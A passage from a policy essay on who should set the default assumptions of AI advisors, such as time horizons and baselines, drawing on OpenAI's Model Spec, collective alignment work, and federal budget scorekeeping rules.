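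Fisher and colleagues propose a "political nutrition label" to make a system's biases visible. An advisor's label could also list its defaults for purchases: a ten-year period, no discount rate, the user's own costs, and a comparison with keeping what the user already has. The researchers warn that a biased model can influence even people who know about its bias, so a label can't replace naming the comparison in the answer itself.

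They also checked how four models handled political questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o presented several viewpoints in 99.3 percent of its answers to opinion questions, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side in about 21 percent. Like the approval study, the test could not detect an assumption that all the viewpoints shared.

### Who should set the defaults, and how should they change?

For now, developers have most of the control over an AI advisor's defaults. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* has a category of "guidelines" that context or a user's history can override without an explicit request. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate voice overrides the guideline against swearing. thezvi lists the instruction to state assumptions and ask clarifying questions among these guidelines, so a model could skip both if the user seemed to be in a hurry.

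OpenAI can revise the document on its own. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describes an August 18, 2026 update that clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. Compliance tests like those in Guo and Wolfe's *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (2026) could check whether a model states how many years it counted, but someone still has to choose how many years it should count.

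Companies that build products on these models have their own interests. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says people should be able to see the important rules behind a model's behavior. It encourages outside developers to follow this principle but doesn't require them to, as long as they comply with OpenAI's usage policies. A heat pump seller, for example, could set its chatbot to count fifteen years and have little reason to tell anyone.

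The public could help choose the defaults. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of a series of prompts. Their preferences matched the rankings a model produced by applying OpenAI's rules to the same answers about 80 percent of the time. OpenAI adopted some of the changes suggested by the mismatches, deferred others, and rejected the rest on principle or as infeasible. It did not take the final proposals back to the participants.

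This method could reveal preferences about default assumptions only if the competing answers differed in those assumptions and people noticed the difference. OpenAI also raises the possibility of several sets of defaults for people with different values. That would suit household decisions, but in a political dispute each side could pick the set that made its own bill look cheap.

Federal budgeting uses a slower process. The Budget Committees, OMB and CBO periodically review their shared scorekeeping guidelines but can change them only if all agree, according to guidance from the White House (2025). Budget Counsel notes that this agreement is rare. The unanimity rule prevents one party from rewriting a guideline to help its own bill, but it also lets any scorekeeper block changes to a bad one. The rule applies only to the guidelines, and in 2025 the Senate used a different power to change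 its baseline.

For questions about public policy, an AI advisor should start from the convention that the legislature's official estimators use and say which one it is using. Users could then compare the answer with published figures, and the developer would not have to invent a baseline for each bill. Official use doesn't make a convention neutral, so the advisor should add a second result under a different convention when the official one is in serious dispute.

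No comparable authority sets the assumptions for most household questions. Developers could adopt a public list written jointly by consumer groups and competing sellers, so that no single company controlled it. Requiring unanimity would be a mistake, because furnace makers could permanently block a change in the default period from ten years to fifteen. A majority vote that takes effect a year later might work better, because sellers couldn't use it to win a current sale. This proposal draws on the budget cases and has not been tested.

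Advisors should also update facts and conventions on different schedules. If new data show that families like this one save $560 a year instead of $700, advisors should use the new figure at once, even if the number of years has to wait for the next review. CBO's late revision of its mandate estimate shows the risk of delaying a correction for the sake of consistency.
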